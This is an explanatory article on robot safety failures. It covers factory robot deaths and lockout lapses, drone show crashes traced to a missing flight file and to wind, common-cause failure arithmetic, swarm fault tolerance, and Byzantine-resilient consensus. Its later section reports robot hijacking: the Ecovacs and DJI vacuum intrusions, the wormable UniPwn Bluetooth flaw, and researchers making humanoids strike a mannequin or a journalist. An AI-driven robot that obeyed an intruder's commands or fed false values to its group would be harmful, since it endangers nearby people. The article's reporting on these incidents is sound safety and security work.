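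Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking a safety standard and causing a death. It admitted that Elsea would have lived if the workers had followed the lockout procedure, so the role of the missing locks is unusually well established for a robot accident. The court fined the company $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution to her estate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In the separate case before OSHRC, a judge upheld most of the contested citations and dismissed others.

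### Wanda Holbrook and the robot from the next zone

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician in Ionia, Michigan, died on 7 July 2015 because part of her production line had not stopped. She was 57 and had worked in the factory's maintenance department for 12 years, according to Food Manufacturing. The fullest account is in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Both sides in the lawsuit accepted that account as the most likely course of events, but no trial had tested it.

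The line made trailer hitches for pickup trucks. The retractable walls between its six enclosed zones stayed partly lowered during production so that robots could pass parts across. Robots in zone 130 placed parts in two fixtures in zone 140. Robots in zone 140 welded the parts, and a robot in zone 150 reached into zone 140 to remove the finished hitches.

A technician who needed to enter a zone pressed a button at its door and waited for a green light. The system then stopped the robots in that zone, raised its walls and kept the neighbouring robots out, while the other zones carried on working. The technician also had to put a lock on the open door. The accident probably happened as follows:

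1. The zone 150 robot reached over the lowered wall to collect a hitch from zone 140. The hitch was misaligned, and the robot stopped with its arm lying across the wall.
2. Holbrook entered zone 150, which shut that zone down. The wall between zones 150 and 140 could not rise, because the arm was in the way.
3. She needed to be in zone 140 to guide the arm free with a hand-held control unit. The rules required her to go out and enter by zone 140's own door, but she climbed over the lowered wall.
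4. Because nobody had used that door, zone 140 kept its power, and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down.
5. After she had moved the arm, sensors in zone 140 apparently reported an empty fixture, although it still held a hitch. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause such an error.
6. A robot from zone 130 brought in a new hitch and crushed her head against the one already there. The zone 140 robots then tried to weld the new part and burned her face.

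The original fault created the need for a repair and also held down the wall that would have separated Holbrook from the live zone. The robot that killed her was following its program. It entered zone 140 because a sensor detected space for a part, but the sensor could not detect people, so the line's controls treated the zone as empty. In the first recorded robot death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, the robot also did not respond to the presence of a person. Layne reports that the arm kept working after it struck the victim, whom nobody found for another 30 minutes.

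Michigan's workplace regulator, which investigated first, concluded that a lockout device could have halted the machine when Holbrook entered and proposed a $7,000 fine for her employer, Ventra Ionia, according to CBS News' *Michigan Company Fined In Employee's Death By Robot* (2016). The conclusion is sound, but she needed to shut down and lock zone 140 in particular. As the line was programmed, a lock on zone 150's door would have left zones 130 and 140 running.

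Her husband, William Holbrook, sued several companies in March 2017. His complaint, quoted in Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*, claimed that the zone 130 robot should never have entered zone 140 and should never have tried to load a full fixture. He inferred that at least one safety system had failed. Later evidence gives little support to the first claim, since the robot's ordinary work took it into zone 140 and nobody had used the door controls that would have kept it out. The evidence supports the second claim better, because the sensors appear to have given a false reading. Neither claim justifies calling the robot "wayward", as Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a list of reports on the case, does.

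The court rulings mostly concerned who could be liable and under which law:

- In August 2019, a judge dismissed one robot maker because none of its machines had been involved, according to Law360.
- In November 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan refused to dismiss Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of the employer that had ordered the line. The same opinion records that Ventra had stopped paying workers' compensation, on the ground that Holbrook had acted outside the scope of her job, and had later settled for $125,000.
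- In September 2021, Judge Hala Jarbou ruled that the software controlling the line was part of a product. Michigan law therefore barred an ordinary negligence claim. This ended the case against Flex-N-Gate, but the product-liability claims against Prodomax, which had designed and built the line, went ahead.

Prodomax had argued that it was not liable because Holbrook misused the line. Her husband did not dispute the misuse, so the question was whether Prodomax could reasonably have foreseen it. Jarbou held that the company had foreseen it, because its engineering manager said the walls were there to keep people from crossing between zones. When lowered, the wall in zone 150 stood only 37 inches (94 cm) above a platform beside it. Jarbou did not rule that the design was defective, and she accepted that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

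### What interlocks, lockout and zones each prevent

An interlock works without the worker having to make a decision, but it protects only people who use the gate. In 1984 a die-casting operator went over, through or around a safety rail instead of using its interlocked entrance, and the back of a moving robot pinned him against a steel pole. No other device could detect him. After his death, NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) recommended backup sensors, such as light curtains or pressure-sensitive floors, that would stop a robot whenever a person crossed the barrier. A working sensor like this in zone 140 could have detected Holbrook after she climbed the wall.

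Lockout prevents the restart even if a colleague makes a mistake at the control panel, but each worker must remember to apply it on every visit. At both Ajin and Ventra, workers hung their locks on an open gate, and the gate's interlock kept the robots off. This protects a worker from a colleague who tries to close the gate, but it gives less protection if the interlock fails, so cutting the energy supply and locking the switch is safer.

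Zones mainly benefit production, since five can go on making parts while a technician repairs the sixth. They protect the technician only if the boundary keeps the neighbouring robots out, which is hard to guarantee where robots routinely reach across it. Within hours of Holbrook's death, the line had been reprogrammed so that opening one door shut down all three zones involved in the accident.

William Holbrook argued that the line should have worked that way from the start. The speed of the change shows that a wider shutdown was technically easy. However, each proper entry to clear a jam would now halt the neighbouring zones as well, which would lose more production and increase the temptation to skip the procedure. A wider shutdown is still safer in a line like this one because it protects a person who enters by one door and then strays into the next zone, although it doesn't protect someone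 who enters without opening a door.

### Why workers go round the safeguards

People take shortcuts into robot cells largely because proper entry takes longer. At Ajin, employees entered the cells routinely because welding dust settled on the sensors and welding tips wore out. Suppose that a proper entry takes two minutes longer than a shortcut and that a line needs 15 entries in a shift. Following the rule then reduces production time by half an hour every shift, while the accident it prevents may not happen for years. Kurt Petermeyer, a regional administrator at OSHA, which had brought the case, said that Ajin "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production", according to Manufacturing Dive. The managers' emails partly support him because they show that the company knew about the shortcuts and tolerated them, but the quoted passages don't include a motive.

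A cell's layout can also make the shortcut attractive. Holbrook could reach the fault by climbing a low wall, while the approved route took her out through one door and in through another. In another Michigan case, described by Michigan State University, employees had to cross the cell area to fetch the hand-held control units, which were on the far side of the gate.

Experience and training do not reliably prevent these deaths. Holbrook had done the job for 12 years. The man who died in 1984 had worked in die-casting for 15 years, had finished a robotics course three weeks earlier, and had heard warnings from fellow workers about going inside the rail. NIOSH noted that experienced workers can become complacent and may recognise the danger of a robot's arm but overlook its moving back end. At Ajin, a new employee could see supervisors enter without locks, and she learned more about the factory's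 real rules from that than from the written procedure.

Regulators still often find the same lockout failures in machinery of all kinds. Lockout violations were again among Michigan's most frequent citations in fiscal year 2025, according to *MIOSHA's FY 2025 Top 10 Citations Signal Strict Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd.

Stricter enforcement would help, and so would giving people fewer reasons to enter the robot's cell. In 1984 NIOSH advised manufacturers to let workers diagnose as many faults as possible from outside the robot's reach. At Ajin, employees could clean some sensors from the front of the cell, where reaching in interrupted a light curtain that guarded the robot. The sensor Elsea was trying to clear was further inside, beyond the curtain's protection.

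## How does one error spread through a whole fleet?

One error can reach every robot in a fleet if they all use the same file or setting, or are exposed to the same weather. A failure can also pass from one robot to the next, as when a drone knocks its neighbour out of the air. The drone show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 seems to have gone wrong in both ways.

### Orlando: the file that nobody sent

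Sky Elements was preparing to fly 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, over Lake Eola. According to the NTSB, about five of them at first failed to accept the launch data. The crew ran the standard checks of the Wi-Fi access points, and about five minutes before showtime every drone was on the network. After the fleet reboot, all but two showed a green status. The crew removed those two, armed the rest and started the countdown.

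The drones took off although nobody had sent the launch file containing the flight paths. They did not rise in even layers as planned. As they lit up and moved to the first picture of the animation, they shifted position and height, and some collided. Many fell, and one flew fast towards the audience. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. According to ABC News, his mother said it cut his mouth and left its imprint on his chest. His parents said he needed open-heart surgery, according to Fox News (2025). In its report, the NTSB says only that he was seriously injured.

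The green display evidently did not indicate whether a drone had the launch file. A drone can have power, a connection and working motors without having the right flight path. The NTSB doesn't explain why the drones could take off without the file, or what paths they followed instead. The report calls the missing paths "final", so the drones may have had an earlier version, but that is a guess.

The company's logs showed two other errors. Someone had rotated the show's position by 7 degrees. If this turned every path by the same amount, the drones would have stayed the same distance apart, so it would not have caused collisions. But it would have shifted any point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres, and in Orlando it put the show's outer boundary too close to the audience. That boundary was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. The NTSB doesn't define this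 distance, but it found that the two errors together reduced the safety area, so the setting presumably let drones stray further than they should have.

The missing file is therefore the more likely reason for the collisions, and the other two errors help explain how a drone could reach a spectator. The NTSB has not yet drawn this conclusion, and no final report appears to be public. The FAA (2026) has since announced that it suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show, but it didn't list them or say which led to the crash. Bad weather is an unlikely cause, since a station two nautical miles away recorded a clear sky and a wind of 6 knots.

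The whole fleet had the error, but most of the drones did not crash. About 48 drones were affected, or a tenth of those that took off. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of them, the police recovered one, and five probably sank in the lake. The pilot let the others finish the show, judging that pausing it would be more dangerous. Whether a drone crashed probably depended on which drones were near it and where they flew.

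Sky Elements has proposed more time on site, more training, and a call to the chief pilot or a deputy, who must verify every step before the show. The call will catch a missing file only if that person checks the file itself, because the fleet will show green even without it.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

Suppose that each of 500 drones fails once in 1,000 shows, independently of the others. Now suppose instead that the drones never fail alone, but that once in 1,000 shows a shared error brings down all 500. The average is the same in both cases, at half a failure per show, but the shows themselves are very different:

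| | Independent failures | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per show | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shows with no failure | 61% | 99.9% |
| Shows with ten or more failures | About 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The crew of a fleet with independent failures loses at least one drone in about four shows out of ten, so they practise dealing with losses and can estimate the failure rate. The shared error gives no such warning before the night it occurs. After 100 shows, there is still a 90 per cent chance that nobody has seen it.

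A single failure can still be dangerous. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators, reported on a show with 540 drones of the model used in Orlando. Vibrations, possibly from a worn motor, gave one drone a false estimate of its height. The drone responded as if it were sinking and climbed out of formation to 196 metres. Its motors cut out because it had crossed the permitted boundary, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres outside the area the crew had cleared. The other drones had their own motors and height estimates, so the fault did not spread to them.

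Real fleets have failures of both kinds. Engineers often describe the mixture with the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure rate in two. A fraction β comes from causes shared with the other components and the rest from causes of its own, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. If p is the chance that a drone fails during a show, then

chance of a shared failure = βp

chance that a given drone fails by itself = (1 − β)p

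With p = 1/1,000 and β = 0.1, the fleet has a mass failure once in 10,000 shows. The average is still half a drone failure per show, of which 0.45 comes from drones failing alone. A company that prevented only these individual failures could therefore cut its average by up to nine-tenths without making a mass failure any less likely.

The same sum shows how much a shared cause weakens redundancy. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses, and do so independently, both fail together once in a million. With β = 0.1, the chance of losing both is

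βp + ((1 − β)p)²

or about one in 10,000, which is 100 times worse. A third sensor of the same kind would hardly change that figure, because the shared cause would disable it too. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of textbook slides, trace the study of this problem to the nuclear industry, where the first guideline on modelling it dates from 1975.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause makes every component in the group fail, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* points out. In Orlando, about a tenth of the drones crashed. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* lists several more elaborate models, some of which allow a shared cause to disable only part of the group, but they all need data on shared failures, which are scarce for drone shows. A careless crew can also raise β without changing the hardware, since ReliaSoft's examples of shared causes include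 miscalibration and improper maintenance.

### Docklands: 500 drones in the same wind

On 14 July 2023, 427 of the 500 drones in a show at Docklands in Melbourne fell into the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has finished its investigation and published official conclusions about the causes in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), unlike in the Orlando case. The crew had checked that the show program had reached all 500 drones, a step that would have saved the Orlando show, but this time the condition the drones shared was the wind.

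The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 metres per second on the ground. The pilot pointed out that they had tested only at ground level, where the wind is usually weaker, but the copilot thought conditions were good enough. The pilot launched the drones, and within half a minute the wind had passed the limit. As the drones moved out over the water, it reached 18.5 metres per second.

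Each drone followed its own timed list of positions, with a gap of about 1.5 metres between neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other, so only accurate flying kept them apart. The ground computer flagged a drone as out of position when it was more than 0.8 metres from its target. Two neighbours that each drifted 0.8 metres towards the other would close the gap, so they could collide before the computer flagged either one.

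The failure also passed from drone to drone, because drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and hit them. A steady wind that pushed every drone equally might have left the gaps between them intact. The manufacturer found that as many as 397 were out of position at once. Their motors were at full power, and some were leaning into the wind at up to 53 degrees, an angle at which only about 60 per cent of the thrust points upwards. The pilot ordered the fleet to hold its position, and the drones received the command but no longer had the power to carry it out. Most sank into the water while the ground computer still showed them in holding mode.

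Spare drones don't protect against a cause like this, because 500 identical drones have the same wind limit. The crew needed to know the wind speed, which a recent version of the software displayed in the top right corner of their screen, but neither pilot knew about the display. The company had given no formal training on the new version and had no procedure for checking that its pilots knew every function. The software did not sound an alarm or flash when the wind passed the limit. The ATSB recommended an alert but did not list its absence as a cause, because nobody can tell whether an alert would have drawn the crew's attention to a display they had never noticed. That is a fair reading, although the pilot said that seeing the figure would probably have led to the show being stopped.

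The pilot was also overloaded. A boat's mast blocked the planned route, so the pilot had to move the show with a function they had never used. This took 18 of the last 30 minutes, with a colleague helping by phone. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the job would have needed about five. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes for the ten-minute show, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The copilot was the company's chief pilot and had more authority in the organisation than the pilot in command. More than 30 earlier shows had passed without incident, but this was weak evidence that a shared failure was unlikely.

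Time pressure seems to have mattered in Orlando too, and Sky Elements wants extra time on site for that reason. In both shows, a late problem distracted the crew shortly before an important check. When a few people prepare hundreds of machines, the whole fleet also depends on their attention, so one distraction can cause the same mistake on every aircraft.

The Docklands crew also set up the show too close to the public. The company's rules required at least 70 metres between the show's boundary and the public, but the pilot left only 47 to 54 metres between the boundary and a public jetty. In the actual wind, the drones would have needed a buffer of more than 100 metres. At least 11 drones crossed the boundary. The ATSB found that the short distance increased the danger to bystanders but did not list it as a cause of the accident.

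The company's wind plan already included the simple precaution of sending up one drone before the other 499, but the pilot did not know this. The ATSB thought it highly likely that a test drone would have met the same wind and shown the crew that the show could not go ahead. The company has since made test flights routine and added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue. A test flight works well against wind because it exposes one drone to the shared danger first. It would be less useful against a wrong flight file, since a drone flying alone has nothing to collide with.

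A more recent accident may have had a different shared cause. On 25 May 2026, 89 of 1,000 drones crashed during the Vivid Sydney festival, and six of them landed on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*. The ATSB (2026) recorded no injuries and filed the case partly under "datalink", the category for problems with the drones' radio connection. The bureau assigned that label early in its investigation and expected to finish its report in the last quarter of 2026. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* described "cascading failures", but a spectator cannot tell whether the drones were disrupting one another or all had the same fault.

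### The US Navy's drone boats

Two accidents during US Navy tests off California in 2025 involved only a few boats, but in one of them a breakdown on one boat was followed by damage to another.

On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said a preliminary investigation found that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision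 off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy's statement doesn't support that.

The towed boat could still act on a command while a person was at the other end of the tow rope, much as halted robots in the factory deaths could restart beside a worker. A switch on the boat that physically disconnected the engine from its controls would have served as a lock, blocking the command whether it came from a mistaken button press or a software fault.

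In July, an uncrewed boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat struck the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Nobody has explained publicly whether the second boat failed to detect the stalled one or detected it but failed to avoid it.

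An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. According to two other people, the Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. The pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software was at fault, or that the two accidents had the same cause.

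### Why a partly failed robot can do more harm than a dead one

The drones in a light show don't respond to one another, so a faulty one can hit its neighbours but cannot send them false information. In a swarm run by local rules, each robot responds to the robots around it. Such a swarm does not depend on a central flight file, and researchers have often assumed that it will keep working if some members fail.

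Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined that assumption for a swarm designed to find a beacon and surround it. Each robot regularly broadcasts a message to those nearby, and if it loses too many connections it turns round to rejoin the group. Winfield and Nembrini listed six possible faults in a robot and worked out how each would affect five things the swarm has to do, such as staying together or avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

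A complete breakdown did the least harm, because the other robots lost contact with the failed robot and steered round it. The serious cases involved a robot that could not travel but might otherwise seem normal, usually because its motors had failed. Such a robot goes on broadcasting, so its neighbours stay close to it and it holds back the swarm. A robot with a broken radio wanders away from the group. Winfield and Nembrini rated that as minor for the swarm, though they noted that a lost robot on the loose may be undesirable. For people nearby, it could be worse than a motor failure.

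Winfield and Nembrini analyse random faults in a small number of robots. They argue that a swarm without a central controller has no single point whose failure would affect every member. This holds for a broken motor, but the robots are identical and run the same control program, so a mistake in the program would be present in all of them even without a central controller. Winfield and Nembrini put such design errors in a separate category and describe them as much harder to analyse for a whole swarm.

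They also sketched a model of the swarm's reliability, R, the chance that it works. A simple model would say that N robots fail only if all of them fail. Theirs separates the chance p₁ that a robot's motors fail from the chance p₆ that it dies completely:

R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

In this formula, one robot with dead motors stops the swarm, but robots that fail completely stop it only if every robot in the swarm does. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best size is between three and four robots. At 500 robots, R would be only 61 per cent. The model exaggerates the problem, since a swarm can sometimes drag itself free of a stuck robot, and Winfield and Nembrini caution readers about the result. It still shows how adding members can make a group less reliable when any one of them can hold up the rest.

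Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the effect with ten e-pucks, small laboratory robots on wheels. The robots moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. No robot could tell where the beacon was, only whether its light was visible. Those that could see it kept slightly further from their neighbours than those in shadow, and this difference pushed the whole group towards the light. It took at least five robots for the effect to appear. The experimenters disabled one or two robots on purpose and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each condition:

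| Condition | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| No slowing effect (baseline) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds |

The times varied so much between runs that the difference between the baseline and one dead robot could be chance, but the effect of one robot with dead motors is too large to be chance. The last figure understates the harm because it leaves out the four of ten runs in which the swarm broke down completely. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the faulty ones, still attracted by their signals.

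To estimate what would happen in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a "k-out-of-N" model, in which a group of N robots works as long as at least k of them do. If r is the chance that one robot is still working after a given time, then

R = the sum of C(N, i) r^i (1 − r)^(N − i), for i from k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. From the experiments, they assumed that a swarm could cope if no more than a tenth of its robots had failed. They also calculated that the time to break free grows in proportion to the number of robots, because a larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go before it is clear. For each robot, they took an average of eight hours between failures, a figure from other researchers' records of 13 robots.

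Ten robots need 879 seconds to break free. On average, about 0.3 of a robot fails in that time, well below the one failure the swarm can tolerate. Forty robots need nearly an hour, during which about 4.6 fail. The swarm can tolerate only four, so its reliability drops to about 50 per cent. Doubling the swarm doubles both the number of robots that might fail and the time in which they might do so. This produces about four times as many failures, but the swarm can tolerate only twice as many. With more reliable robots, the problem appears only in larger swarms. If the time between failures rises from eight hours to 24, the largest swarm with 90 per cent reliability grows from about 20 robots to 70.

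The exact numbers are not a reliable guide to other machines. The tests used no more than ten robots, and the rule that a tenth may fail is an extrapolation. The swarm's task was to reach a lamp, so "failure" meant getting stuck, which might be the safest outcome near people. But in other groups too, a robot can harm the rest by continuing to take part after it has stopped working properly.

Millard (2016) notes that adding more robots cannot solve the problems that partly failed ones cause, and proposes that robots detect faults in each other. A robot that stops sending signals is easy to notice, but one with dead motors still sends normal signals, so its neighbours would have to compare those signals with how it moves. A robot that deliberately sends false information would be even harder to detect.

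Many faults also develop slowly, and a swarm can deal with those before they do damage. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) compared resolving potential faults before they hinder the swarm with waiting for a failure. Acting early worked as well or better in almost all the cases tested. It suits faults like the worn motor that may have sent the British drone out of formation, but it would not have helped in Orlando, where the drones were missing a file and the preliminary report mentions no worn parts.

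## Can an intruder or a faulty member turn the other robots against their owners?

An intruder can take over thousands of robots at once if they all take commands from one server. If the robots share a software flaw, one hijacked machine may be able to hijack the next. Public cases from 2024 to 2026 include examples of both, but no reported injuries. A faulty robot usually can't command its neighbours, but it can mislead them if they act on its reports.

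### One robot, one server or an infection

An intruder who gets into one robot, for instance with its owner's stolen password, controls only that robot. An attack on the server that commands a fleet can reach every robot connected to that server. In an infection, a hijacked robot attacks others near it, and each of those can do the same, so the intruder's control spreads without the intruder doing anything more.

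These attacks need different remedies. A new password shuts an intruder out of one account but doesn't fix a server that accepts orders from the wrong people. Switching off the server won't stop an infection that passes between robots by short-range radio.

One weakness can affect many robots because they run identical software. Some also share credentials, the passwords or digital keys that show a command comes from someone allowed to give it. An intruder can buy one robot, study it at home for months and use what they learn against robots they have never seen. Giving each robot a separate key would limit how many robots a stolen key could control, but it would not fix a flaw in the software that checks the keys.

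A weakness that robots share can cause a common-cause failure by chance. Intruders also search for such weaknesses, because exploiting one lets them compromise the most robots with the least work.

### Hijacked vacuum cleaners

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in Minnesota, Los Angeles and El Paso, according to Digital Trends. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) reports that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard fragments of a voice from his robot and saw in the app that someone was using its camera and remote control. He restarted the robot, but the voice came back shouting racial slurs, so he turned it off. The robot in Los Angeles chased a dog while abuse came from its speaker. The one in El Paso shouted slurs until someone unplugged it, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums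 to shout racial slurs and chase pets*.

Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords stolen from other services, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). If the company was right, the intruders broke into accounts one at a time and had no way to reach the whole fleet. However, security researchers had already told Ecovacs about significant flaws in its robots and app, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). Australia's ABC, which broke the story, had also taken over one of the company's robots in a test. How many robots were hijacked is unclear.

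In a case reported in February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller. DJI's servers accepted the credential for his own robot as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026). The servers had checked that he was a genuine customer but had not restricted him to his own machine (DroneXL, 2026). He could drive the robots and use their cameras and microphones, and he says he tried this with a friend, according to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. A social media post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts the number of exposed robots above 10,000.

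Azdoufal had no hostile purpose, and he reported the problem to DJI. He could reach the robots without any of them being faulty. Encrypting the messages between robot and server did not stop him, because the server itself gave him access he should not have had. But a central server also makes repairs quick. DJI sent two automatic patches, on 8 and 10 February, according to Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data*.

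A robot vacuum cleaner can do little physical harm, and its owner can pick it up. The same mistake on a server that controls heavier machines could endanger people in thousands of places at once.

### Can one Unitree robot infect another?

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw let an attacker within radio range take complete control of two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1.

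In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre report that all units shared the same built-in keys. Two of them discovered UniPwn, so their paper is not independent confirmation. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, adds that the G1 shares much of its built-in software, its Bluetooth set-up and its cloud service with the four-legged models. This helps explain how a single flaw could affect robots with such different bodies.

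Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find nearby robots and take them over on its own. Hackaday (2025) describes UniPwn as one of the first public exploits to cover an entire line of robots. The disclosure showed that such an infection was possible but did not report an outbreak. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that the actual spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

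Researchers have since passed control from one robot to another in small tests. In one demonstration, they hijacked a commercial humanoid with spoken commands, and it then took over a second robot that was not connected to the network. This took minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The researchers then had a robot walk up to a mannequin on the stage and strike it. Keeping a robot offline evidently does not protect it if it still accepts short-range radio signals.

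Qu Shipei, of the security company Darknavy, took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. After about a minute the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the journalist, swinging its fist, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. Qu was giving the orders, and the person holding the controller could not have used it to stop the robot. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a conference talk, Qu traces the danger to weaknesses in the robots' radios, cloud services and onboard AI. At the talk, the Darknavy team also showed a robot punching a test dummy when it heard a codeword, according to heise online's *39C3*.

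The problem outlasted UniPwn. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme found another route to full control of the G1 during about three months of study. One of the flaws resembled DJI's, because Unitree's server would help any customer get into a robot without checking who owned it. Unitree had fixed that flaw by 6 August 2026. The remaining flaws are in the robot's own software, which is harder to fix. Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room, so how it would work in a building full of them is unknown. He warns that an intruder could turn off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

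| Case | Kind of event | Robots reached | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuum cleaners, May 2024 | Real intrusions | At least three; total unknown | None |
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Disclosure by researchers | Four models exposed; no known outbreak | None |
| Humanoid hijacked by voice | Demonstration | Two | None; a robot struck a mannequin |
| DJI vacuum cleaners, February 2026 | Accidental access by an owner | About 7,000 | None |
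| Unitree G1, August 2026 | Test by a researcher | Two | None |

The real intruders got into small household robots, while researchers controlled the tests on machines strong enough to hurt someone. This difference may only be because few humanoids are in use.

Security also varies between manufacturers. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that the field widely treats Spot, the four-legged robot from the US company Boston Dynamics, as a benchmark for security. Unitree began building a dedicated security team only in 2025, according to heise online. Military robots aren't necessarily better protected. The survey lists several significant vulnerabilities, disclosed in October 2025, in a robot that armed forces use for perimeter security and reconnaissance.

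### How one false report can mislead a group

An intruder who controls one robot may not need to infect the others. Robots in a swarm run by local rules often have to agree on a number, such as a speed, a direction or the position of an object. Commonly, each robot averages its own value with its neighbours' values and repeats this until all the values are nearly the same.

A Byzantine robot, which sends wrong or inconsistent information because of a fault or an attack, can easily exploit this method by sending the same number every time and ignoring everyone else's. The others keep moving towards that number because it is the only one that never changes. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, cite earlier proofs that one such robot can bring a whole group to any value it sends. If that value is a height or a speed, the result could endanger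 anyone nearby.

LeBlanc and colleagues propose a rule called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, which discards extreme values before averaging. The designer first chooses F, the largest number of bad members the group should tolerate. At each step, every normal robot does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values higher than its own, it drops the F highest. If there are fewer than F, it drops them all.
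3. It does the same with the F lowest of the values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values, including its own.

The new value is

x(new) = Σ w_j x_j

where x_j are the remaining values and w_j are positive weights that add up to 1. In the simplest version, all the weights are equal.

Suppose drones are agreeing on a height, with F = 1. One drone holds 11 metres and receives 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100 from its neighbours. It drops 100, the highest value above its own, and 10, the lowest below it. It then averages its own 11 with the remaining 11, 12 and 13, which gives 11.75 metres. Averaging all six values would give about 26.2 metres.

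The drone has also discarded 10, which may have been an honest report, because it cannot tell which neighbour is faulty. But no false value can take the drone outside the range of the honest ones. If at most F values are false, any that lie above every honest value must be among the F highest, so the drone drops them. Likewise, any that lie below every honest value must be among the F lowest, which the drone also drops.

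The protection depends on choosing F correctly. If the neighbour that reported 13 instead reports a false 100, the drone drops only one of the two false values, and its new height is 33.5 metres.

### Why the robots need the right connections

W-MSR keeps the normal robots within their original range in any network, but it can't always bring them to agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots and F = 2. The robots form two groups of four, and each robot is connected to all the others in its own group and to two robots in the other group. All the robots in one group start with the value a, and those in the other start with b.

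Each robot receives two values that differ from its own, both from the other group. It discards both because it must drop up to two extreme values on each side of its own. This leaves only the values from its own group, so the two groups never agree, even though every robot is honest. The network looks well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it in two would require removing five of the eight robots.

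The robots therefore need enough direct connections between groups. LeBlanc and colleagues prove an exact condition for up to F bad members that each send the same false value to all their neighbours. Take any two groups of robots that do not overlap. At least one of these statements must be true:

- Every robot in one of the groups receives values from at least F + 1 robots outside its own group.
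- Across the two groups together, at least F + 1 robots each receive values from at least F + 1 robots outside their own group.

This property is called (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness. A robot with F + 1 outside sources can drop F of their values and still use one, so outside information gets through. Having F + 1 such robots matters because up to F of them may be bad and pass nothing on.

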